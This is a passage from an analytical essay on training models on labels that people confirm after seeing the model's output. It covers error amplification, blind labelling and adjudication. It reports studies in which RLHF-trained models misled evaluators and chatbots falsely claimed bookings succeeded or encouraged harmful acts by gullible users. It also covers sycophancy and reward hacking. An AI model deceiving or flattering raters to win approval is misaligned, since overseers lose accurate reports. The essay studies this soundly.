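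Version 2 gives the scan a probability *p* of cancer, and the label *y* is 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. The usual training rule pushes the model's log-odds in proportion to *y* − *p*. If *p* is 0.6 and *y* is 1, the push is 0.4 towards "cancer". The calculation treats *y* as fixed, ignoring that the radiologist's label might have depended on version 1's output. So version 2 learns to copy the confirmed error, but it isn't pushed towards outputs that radiologists would find more convincing.

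In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, people respond, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward is confirmation, anything that raises the chance of confirmation also raises the expected reward. Developers train language models on human approval in roughly this way.

A hypothetical model can write its reports in two styles. Reports in style A are right 80% of the time, and people confirm 75% of them. Reports in style B sound more certain, but they are right only 70% of the time, and people confirm 85% of them. If the reward is 1 for a confirmed report and 0 otherwise, a model that uses style B for a share *p* of its reports has an average reward of 0.75 + 0.10*p*, which is highest when it always uses B. If training moves the model from an equal mix to style B alone, the share of its reports that people confirm rises from 80% to 85%, while the share that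 are right falls from 75% to 70%. A developer who tracked only confirmation would think the model had improved, even though people must be confirming at least 15 wrong reports out of every 100 in style B.

Some methods fall in between. A developer might keep only the reports that people accepted and train the model to imitate them. Each round is ordinary supervised training on stored data, but reports in style B are more likely to pass the filter. If the two styles start out equally common, 53% of the accepted reports are in style B, so the next version uses B slightly more often. After ten rounds, about 78% of reports would be in style B. A developer can avoid this filter by keeping every case and replacing rejected reports with people's corrections, though errors that people confirmed would remain in the training data.

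Another common method is to fit a second model to stored confirmations and use its predictions as the reward for the first. The second model can learn that people tend to confirm style B. Reinforcement learning then pushes the first model towards B, even if nobody looks at its new outputs.

### Choosing the version that people accept most often

A developer who trains only on stored labels can still reward persuasion by releasing the version with the highest acceptance rate. If radiologists review 100 reports from a version that writes in style A and 100 from one that writes in style B, the style B version will have the higher acceptance rate more than nine times out of ten.

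In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used a simple experiment to show that selection can change what a learning system does. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the training method would teach that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "hidden" if it would not. In their terms, the incentive to persuade is present whenever the score depends on confirmation, but supervised training can leave it hidden.

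Their test had two random quantities to predict, both with an average of zero, so zero was the best immediate prediction for each. But if a learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. A high prediction therefore worsened the current score but made the later task easier. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments to reduce the current error, almost never made the high prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often made the high prediction, even though the measure of performance had not changed.

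Avoiding explicit selection doesn't always prevent this behaviour. In a related test, a reinforcement learning method set to consider only immediate rewards still pursued the later benefit in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues largely prevented the behaviour in both tests by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another, but this did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

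Selecting for persuasion is easier with confirmed labels than it was in these tests, because a persuasive output is rewarded on the same case in which it persuades the labeler. But choosing the best of ten versions puts much less pressure on a model than reinforcement learning on thousands of outputs, and it can only use differences that already exist between the versions.

### Copied errors in intensive-care records

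The best-known simulation of training on influenced labels copies a model's wrong predictions into the labels but does not include persuasion. In 2020, Adam and colleagues used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. A model predicted which patients would die. Whenever it wrongly predicted death for a patient in a new batch, the simulation changed the stored label to "died" with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model. It then updated the model on the altered labels and tested it on unaltered ones.

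In one experiment, the researchers shuffled the records and updated a logistic regression model up to 50 times. The false positive rate started at 20%, meaning that the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. This rate kept rising with further updates, while the AUROC stayed stable.

A small simulation of 1,000 patients shows how both can happen. The model flags 70 of the 100 patients who die and 180 of the 900 who survive. The simulation changes some of the flagged survivors' labels to "died". The developer, who sees only the stored labels, then resets the threshold so that the model again flags 20% of recorded survivors.

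| Clinicians' trust | Recorded deaths | Apparent false positive rate before the reset | True false positive rate after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 190 | 11% | 28% |
| 100% | 280 | 0% | 36% |

With full trust, all 180 false alarms turn into recorded deaths, and the model appears to make no false alarms. To flag 20% of the remaining 720 recorded survivors, the developer has to lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of them. The model now flags 324 of the 900 true survivors. It still ranks the patients in the same order, so the AUROC hasn't changed. False alarms would have risen more slowly in the actual experiment, because Adam and colleagues set the threshold using the original training data as well. When they left the threshold fixed, the problem got worse.

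A separate experiment used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to follow the records year by year. With clean labels, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on the first two years and never updated. With altered labels, the never-updated model did better. In a comparison of update methods, retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst choices, although hospitals often favour recent data because patients and treatments change. Including the original training data slowed the decline in performance.

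Adam and colleagues also compared full trust in the model with constant trust levels from 50% to 90%. They plotted the results as curves without stating figures for each level. Lower trust considerably slowed the rise in false positives, both for random forests and for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. Varying the clinicians' own false positive rate from 1% to 20% made little difference.

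They also tried letting trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose. This helped with XGBoost but not with random forests, because trust depended on the false positive rate in the original training data. The random forest's rising threshold lowered that rate even as the model got worse on new patients. Real clinicians might find it even harder to adjust their trust, since they would be comparing predictions with records that the model had already influenced.

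The researchers explain the altered labels with the example of a patient wrongly moved to palliative care, which is the event route. But the algorithm only changes a stored label, so it could equally represent a doctor recording a wrong diagnosis because she trusted the model. It arguably fits this second case better, because it leaves out patients whom a correct warning saved. It is still an incomplete simulation of confirmed diagnoses because it never changes a label from positive to negative, as can happen when a radiologist defers to a model that misses a tumour.

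### Later work on error amplification

In 2022, Adam and colleagues called this decline "error amplification" and studied what speeds it up. They mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a positive label. With an initial false positive rate of 20%, neural networks with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, although the networks did better on clean labels once they had enough data. A more flexible model can fit the copied errors more closely, but at an initial rate of 10%, flexibility made no clear difference. Standard methods of preventing overfitting slowed the decline substantially.

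The altered labels were hard to find afterwards. The researchers tried several methods for identifying mislabelled cases, and none did better than chance on a set of credit records. A mistake copied from the model often comes with many others like it, so it is less likely than a random mistake to conflict with the labels of similar cases.

The most effective remedy they tested was also the crudest. It dropped every new case that the model had predicted to be positive. This removes the altered labels, but it also removes every positive that the model correctly identified, so the only new positives left for training are the ones it missed. In the 2020 study, dropping these cases improved the AUROC even with clean labels, so some of the remedy's apparent success may be specific to these records.

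Retraining can also go wrong when a prediction changes the outcome it predicted. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) argues that if an existing risk score prompts treatment, a new score fitted to the resulting data will be miscalibrated once it replaces the old one. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining.

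The effect may be smaller in practice. For the Toronto alert system CHARTwatch, Colacci and colleagues estimated that each retraining would change the AUROC by less than 2%, though the changes would add up over time. They based this estimate partly on how often alerts had prevented deterioration, a rate closest to 10%, the lowest they simulated.

None of these results supports premise 3. The models got worse because their training data contained errors, and nothing in the simulations could have rewarded a more convincing output.

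### A model that reports what the labeller will believe

Fixed labels can still reward something other than the truth. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show. Another part, the "reporter", answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on situations that people can judge correctly from the video.

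Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" reports what the system has inferred about the vault. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

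If the people labelling the data make systematic mistakes, the human simulator scores better than a model that reports the truth, because it can match their mistakes. For example, radiologists might have recorded a kind of harmless scar as cancer in 100 of 10,000 scans because version 1 flagged it. A model that correctly identifies the scars is marked wrong on those 100 scans, while a model that predicts what the radiologists wrote can match all 100 labels. The second model simulates radiologists who have seen version 1's output, so it reproduces their deference to version 1 along with their own errors.

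A human simulator predicts what people will believe without changing their beliefs, so this is still not persuasion. But the same ability becomes more dangerous when confirmation is the reward, because a model that can predict which reports a radiologist will accept can also produce the ones she is most likely to accept.

Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough for them to reject a method. They don't claim that training will always produce a human simulator. They expect that a method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would tolerate a few labelling errors. They suggest that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. Confirmed labels are unlikely to have an error rate anywhere near that low. The proposed remedies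 include using a second AI system to point out how a labeller might be wrong, and rechecking the few cases that most affect the result. Rechecking is much less practical if deference has produced hundreds of similar errors.

Even perfect labels would not distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator, which gives the answers a person would believe, because both would match the labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal meant to rule out the human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that picks at random among the situations a person would consider possible, which makes its answers vary without making them more honest.

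Some evidence suggests that a model can retain the right answer while giving a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could still usually recover the correct answer. But these models had learned to answer correctly when the name was absent, whereas a model that has only ever seen the scars labelled as cancer may have no correct answer to recover.

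### Easy checks and bare numbers

One reply to the argument is that people mostly confirm what is true when they can check it easily. In the two-style example, suppose reviewers fully check a random half of the reports, confirming exactly those that are right, and treat the rest as before. They would then confirm 77.5% of reports in either style, so the reward would favour neither. If they checked more than half, it would favour A.

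People don't check at random. The online workers who reviewed emission figures caught most of the simple errors but missed most of those that took specialist knowledge to spot. A model trained on confirmation could learn to use style A for claims that reviewers can easily check and style B for the rest. Its overall record would look good, but its persuasive errors would be concentrated where reviewers were least able to catch them.

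Another reply is that many models output only a number or a category, which should persuade less than an argued report. A cancer score contains no selective evidence or reassuring phrases, so training has far fewer ways to make it persuasive. That is a good reason to worry less about such models, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose radiologists who would have disagreed with the model defer to it 30% of the time when it outputs "cancer" and 60% of the time when it outputs "no cancer", perhaps because a false alarm is easier to spot than a miss. On a scan that 55% of radiologists would call cancer unaided, they would confirm "cancer" about 69% of the time and "no cancer" about 78% of the time. A reward for confirmation would therefore teach the model to output "no cancer" on such a scan, even though most radiologists would have called it cancer on their own.

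The experiments on clinicians don't show how much more persuasive a report with arguments would be than a bare prediction. Suggested categories and percentages alone misled many clinicians. Adding explanations to the biased predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment didn't mislead clinicians further, but nobody had optimized those explanations to win agreement.

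## Experiments on models trained for human approval

Developers train language models to win people's approval, mainly through **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments and supplies the reward for training the first. This is the clearest large-scale case of training on labels from people who have already seen the model's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the technique well established but warns that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

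A rating should depend on the model's output, so it fails the offline condition by design. This is harmless if the developer wants to know which of two poems people prefer, but it becomes a problem when the developer uses the rating to establish a fact, such as whether a program works.

### Evaluators who judged answers and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked,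 and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One predicted people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other predicted general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. Passing these tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

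| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

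Evaluators didn't put in less effort when they checked the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the questions for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, and its clear structure let evaluators see which condition it had missed. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but evaluators couldn't follow its logic, so they wrote three tests instead, and it passed them all.

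### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious flaws in the training. The code for the question task had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model had almost no way to improve except by making its arguments more convincing.

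The critics fixed these flaws in the setup that used the general reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The gain in accuracy depended on giving the models the full text. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing-text problems but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They still say this is not reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. But higher reward with flat accuracy is close to what Wen and colleagues reported, so a model could pass this check and still have become more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained only one of the three setups. In the programming task,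 they found that the code had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

According to the critics, the original paper's first author defended the design by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

The critics accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. I think they are right to doubt that the experiment shows how strongly this incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF. The experiment's flaws still suggest that training rewards persuasion most when neither the model nor the rater has the information to get the answer right. With confirmed diagnoses, those cases would be faint or ambiguous scans.

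### Simulated users who approve of bad answers

Ordinary users also rate chatbots, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate such users and repeatedly trained a small chatbot on their ratings. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often reported that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as stealing or abusing drugs, and the trained chatbot encouraged them.

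The researchers then made only 2% of users in this last setting gullible. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because each user's messages came with a description of the user's character.

Average approval would hardly reveal that a chatbot gives harmful replies only to gullible users. Suppose 2% of users are gullible and approve of 90% of harmful replies and 40% of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 70% of honest replies. If the chatbot switches from honest to harmful replies for the gullible users alone, the developer sees overall approval rise slightly, from 69.4% to 70.4%.

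The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training set, improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot instead discouraged users from booking.

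The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment shows how exploitable ratings affect training, not how many real people would give them. They also expect paid annotators to be harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about who will rate it. But a diagnostic model might be able to infer which radiologists will confirm its result if the scan's file identifies the hospital or scanner.

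### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' ratings. This version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the GPT-4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, partly reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

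Users' approval influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the favourable results.

The episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a related problem at Meta, where developers trained a model partly to attract "Love" reactions. These reactions rose by 28% in live tests, but the developers reported that optimizing for them led to reward hacking.

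### Giving the rater more information

Some researchers have tried to make the rater harder to mislead. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot that could see product details hidden from its simulated customers. When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training but their purchases met their needs less and less. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution that a customer wanted. When customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the chatbot, both their satisfaction and the value of their purchases rose.

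A language model supplied the training ratings, though Liang and colleagues also found that real people did better with the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports further signs that models are indifferent to truth after RLHF, but it tested models from the same project, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a task closer to confirming a label. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and based its reward on whether a weaker AI judge accepted its final answer as correct. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions, but fewer solutions were correct.

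Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act also as a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when trained on the true answers. But the critic could also mislead the judge. In early trials it won almost every case by writing at length, so they limited it to 150 words.

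### How persuasive current models are

Current models can be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with elite debaters and professional canvassers in conversations about British policy. On a 100-point scale, the models moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In a separate experiment, a model raised about three times as much in extra charitable donations as canvassers did.

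The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to spot false claims, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

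The effect on people's views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This decline would not reduce the effect on a confirmed label, because the person confirming it records the label while the effect is strongest.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) supports the premise that training can find and reinforce persuasion. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also reduced accuracy. But the participants were forming opinions on political issues, whereas a radiologist can compare a model's claims with the scan.

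### Noisy ratings or persuasion

An alternative explanation for these results is that raters make mistakes, and training exploits those mistakes without changing anyone's mind. A model rewarded for passing two simple tests will write programs that pass simple tests, so an evaluator who relies on similar tests will approve some broken programs, however the model presents them.

Random mistakes by raters can't explain the results. If raters approved 30% of wrong outputs regardless of content, training couldn't raise that rate. In all three of Wen and colleagues' setups, the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users could learn to do so only because ratings varied predictably with the type of user.

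It is harder to rule out that training steers a model towards problems or errors that raters would have missed anyway. The best evidence against this comes from the question task, where each question had only two possible answers. A model that was wrong both before and after training must have given the same wrong answer each time, so only its argument had changed. Approval still rose by about 24 points with either reward model, which the difficulty of the questions can't explain. The programming results are more ambiguous, because the wrong programs before and after training were different, and the bugs in the later ones may just have been harder to find with simple tests.

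Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of approximations of human judgment. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it did with the approximations. Further training on the task therefore does not fully explain the larger increase.

The trained model's arguments did mislead real people more often, so the flaws that Chandna and colleagues found don't cancel this evidence. But those flaws make the experiment a poor guide to how much a model would learn to persuade if its training also gave it a fair chance to learn the right answers.

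### From arguments to labels and probabilities

These findings may not transfer directly to diagnostic models, because the clearest evidence of persuasion comes from arguments for a fixed answer. A model that outputs only "cancer" or "no cancer" can only favour the answer that people accept more readily. If training also affects the probability the model states or which findings it displays, the model could adjust those to gain acceptance too.

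Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a widely used model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The company trains Tab by reinforcement learning on whether users accept the suggestions, and releases new versions throughout the day. Cursor reports that a model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model may therefore have improved its acceptance rate mainly by withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected, without persuading anyone. A diagnostic model could raise its confirmation rate in the same way, by flagging only obvious tumours. Failing to flag a doubtful scan could harm a patient far more than a missing suggestion harms a programmer.

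Writing radiology reports or explaining forecasts is more like the question task, because the model can vary how it argues for an answer. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a diagnostic or forecasting model trained on people's confirmations learns to present cases so that people confirm its predictions. Training would reward this only weakly if official figures resolved a forecasting model's questions, and more strongly if people rated its explanations.

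Researchers could test this with archived scans whose biopsy results are known. They would train two copies of a report-writing model, rewarding one when radiologists confirmed its reports and the other when its reports matched the biopsies. Other radiologists would then read reports on scans where both copies had given the same wrong diagnosis. If they confirmed more of the reports from the copy trained on confirmations, the difference would have to come from how that copy presented the case. Both copies and any reward model would need access to the full scan to avoid repeating the flaw in the question task.

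## Blind labelling and independent adjudication

In blind labelling, developers have people label cases without knowing the model's predictions. This stops the labellers from deferring to the model, provided they can't infer its predictions. The predictions can still affect the labels by changing the events themselves or what gets recorded about them.

### What to hide from the reader

Removing the score from the screen is not enough to blind a second reader, because a prediction soon spreads to other documents. If a model's output for a mammogram is "cancer likely", the software may mention a suspicious cluster in a draft report, and a nurse may write "AI alert, urgent follow-up" in the chart. A second radiologist who opens the chart a week later can learn the prediction from either note. Whoever prepares the case for her should give her the image and the patient's history as they stood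 before the model ran.

Information about the test under evaluation can also reach medical expert panels, which settle a diagnosis when no single test can. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that used such panels. In six of them, the panel received the treating doctor's own diagnosis, which may have relied on that test. In 79, the panel worked from written summaries, whose wording could reveal a result if the writer knew it.

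The order and selection of cases can also reveal the prediction. Some software puts the scans with the highest scores at the top of the list, so a reader who knows this has reason to find the first few suspicious. If a hospital sends a scan for a second reading only when the model has flagged it, the second reader knows the prediction before she opens the file. The developer can avoid both problems by mixing flagged and unflagged cases in random order and not telling readers the proportions.

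Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) took a similar precaution in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They asked a panel to grade 50 knee X-rays for arthritis and added ten more, chosen to include borderline knees, so that the panel would be less inclined to sort every knee into healthy or diseased.

A developer can check whether predictions are leaking to readers by asking them to guess the model's prediction for each case. A reader who has no information about the prediction will usually guess that it matches her own answer. If she often guesses correctly when the model's answer differed from hers, either the prediction is reaching her or she has learned how the model tends to answer.

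### Judging first and seeing the prediction afterwards

In some systems, the radiologist records her own answer before seeing the model's, and can then revise it. This produces a blind label only if the developer keeps her first answer as the label. If the software overwrites it with the revised answer, the label is a confirmed one, though unlike with other confirmed labels, the radiologist had formed an opinion before she saw the prediction. A hospital can use the revised answer to treat the patient and still score the model against the first one.

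People vary in how much they revise their answers after seeing a model's prediction. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight of them had to answer before seeing the software's predictions. They then changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that had differed from the prediction. The 51 high-school students who labelled knee X-rays for Baltay and colleagues also answered first, but they were easier to sway. They adopted the classifier's answer in about 22% of disagreements, assuming all their revisions moved towards it.

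Knowing they could change their first answers did not make the students careless with them. Those answers matched the existing labels 60.4% of the time, the same rate as their answers in a separate session without the classifier.

Showing the prediction after every case creates another problem. By the 200th scan, a reader has seen 199 predictions and may have picked up patterns from them, such as treating a certain kind of shadow as harmless. These earlier predictions may influence her first answer on that scan, even though she hasn't yet seen the model's prediction for it. Developers can prevent this by collecting all the first answers before revealing any predictions.

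### Safeguards that leave the prediction visible

Developers who want labellers to see the model's prediction have tried to make them less likely to defer to it. The table compares three attempts. The first row covers the analysts who assigned topics to school improvement plans, some of whom had instructions to be sceptical.

| Safeguard | What the researchers measured | No prediction | Prediction shown | Prediction with safeguard |
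|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Analysts' agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| First answer, delay or display on request | Online participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| First answer | Flagged findings that veterinary radiologists also reported | about 61% | 71% | 65% |

The second row comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. These three safeguards worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

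The 61% in the last row is an estimate for the eight veterinary radiologists' first answers, based on how many they later changed. The 71% comes from the other 11 radiologists, who saw the predictions from the start.

On these figures, the warning removed about a tenth of the suggestions' effect and the other safeguards removed roughly half. The estimates are imprecise, especially for the small groups of analysts and radiologists. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative design in AI conversations, cites an experiment in which three such safeguards failed to reduce the bias when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. This was particularly true of participants who least enjoyed effortful thinking.

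Halving deference may be worthwhile for patients, but it still leaves the model's measured accuracy too high. In the earlier example, where people working alone agreed with the model on 70% of cases, cutting the deference rate from 50% to 25% lowers the model's score only from 85% to 77.5%. Recording people's answers before they see the prediction would remove the remaining 7.5 points, and in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment it didn't make the radiologists noticeably slower.

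### A small blind sample

A developer doesn't have to label everything blind to find out whether its accuracy figure is inflated. A random sample will do. If blind readers agree with the model on 70% of 400 cases, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400) = 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points. The true rate of agreement is therefore probably between 65.5% and 74.5%. If the model scores 85% against its confirmed labels, the 15-point gap is far too large to be chance. For a hospital that reads 40,000 scans a year, the sample is 1% of the work.

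By the earlier formula, the same 400 cases also give a rough deference rate of 50% (15 points out of 30), or about 41% to 57% with the margin of error. This estimate is valid only if the blind readers are similar to the people who confirm the labels.

Simple random sampling works badly for rare conditions. Screening finds cancer in roughly 5 women per 1,000, so 400 random mammograms would include about two cancers. The developer can instead draw 200 flagged scans and 200 unflagged ones, mix them, and weight the results afterwards. Suppose the model flags 10% of all scans, and blind readers agree with it on 60% of the flagged scans and 98% of the others. Overall agreement is 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 98%, or 94.2%. The 60% figure for flagged scans is more useful, because the overall figure mostly reflects easy negatives.

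### Why more readers don't remove a shared influence

Taking the majority answer of several readers works well when they are blind to the model's prediction and make different mistakes. Suppose each of three readers is wrong on 20% of yes/no cases, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two readers are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time.

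Now suppose all three readers see a wrong suggestion, and each defers to it in half of the cases she would otherwise have got right. Each reader is then wrong 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% of the time. If the readers decide independently whether to defer, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8% of the time, more often than a single reader. Adding two more readers raises this to about 68%.

| Readers | Majority wrong, blind | Majority wrong after a wrong suggestion |
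|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 60% |
| Three | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| Five | 5.8% | 68.3% |

In this example, each reader is wrong half the time when the deference rate is 37.5%. Extra readers help below that rate, but above it they make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote, as happened when crowd workers voted on GPT-4's suggested tags.

Assuming that the blind readers err independently overstates the accuracy of their majority label, because they tend to make errors on the same difficult cases. If all three were wrong on the same 20% of cases, the majority would also be wrong on 20%. Real panels have error rates between that figure and the one calculated under independence.

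Adding one blind reader at the end to settle disagreements also leaves many errors uncorrected. In the example, two readers who have both seen a wrong suggestion are both wrong in 36% of cases. They disagree in 48%, and only those cases reach the blind adjudicator. If she is wrong on a fifth of them, 45.6% of the final labels are wrong. That is better than 64.8%, but she never sees the 36% of cases in which the first two readers agreed on the wrong label.

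A similar problem arises when a developer starts with blind labels but rechecks only the ones that contradict the model. Suppose a blind reader agrees with the model on 700 of 1,000 cases, and an adjudicator reviews the other 300 and sides with the model on 100. The model's score rises from 70% to 80%. The score could not have fallen, because nobody reviewed the 700 cases where the reader and the model agreed, and they may have made the same mistake in some of them. A fair recheck would also include a random sample of those 700 cases, and the adjudicator would not know which answer came from the model.

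### What medical panels do in practice

*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a 2025 review by Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, covered 318 studies in which experts decided who had a condition. Almost a third of the studies evaluated software. The panel received the result of the index test in 18% of the studies, and another 6% did not report whether it had. In the older set of 81 studies, Bertens and colleagues found that 53 (65%) reported whether the panel was blind to any test results, and only 23 stated that the researchers had withheld the index test.

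Studies also differ in how the experts reach a decision. In 33% of the 318 studies, each expert judged the cases alone, and the researchers then combined the answers. In 27%, the panel discussed every case together, so one member who knew the model's prediction could influence all the others. In 11%, the experts judged alone first and then discussed only their disagreements. The method was unclear in about a fifth of the studies.

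Hiding an informative index test can make some of the panel's diagnoses worse, as can blinding in general. Kellerhuis and colleagues accept this but recommend usually withholding the result, because it is hard to predict whether hiding or showing it will cause the larger error in a given study.

A panel can also decide twice, first without the index test and then with it. Researchers can then score the test against the first diagnosis and see how much the test result changed the panel's diagnosis. Only two of the 81 older studies did this. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, judged that staged procedures would take too much time and staff on the scale it needed. Staged procedures could be practical for a random sample of patients.

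Researchers sometimes drop cases that a panel can't agree on, but Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against it. The remaining cases are easier, so almost any model will look more accurate on them.

### Knee X-rays that a blind panel could not settle

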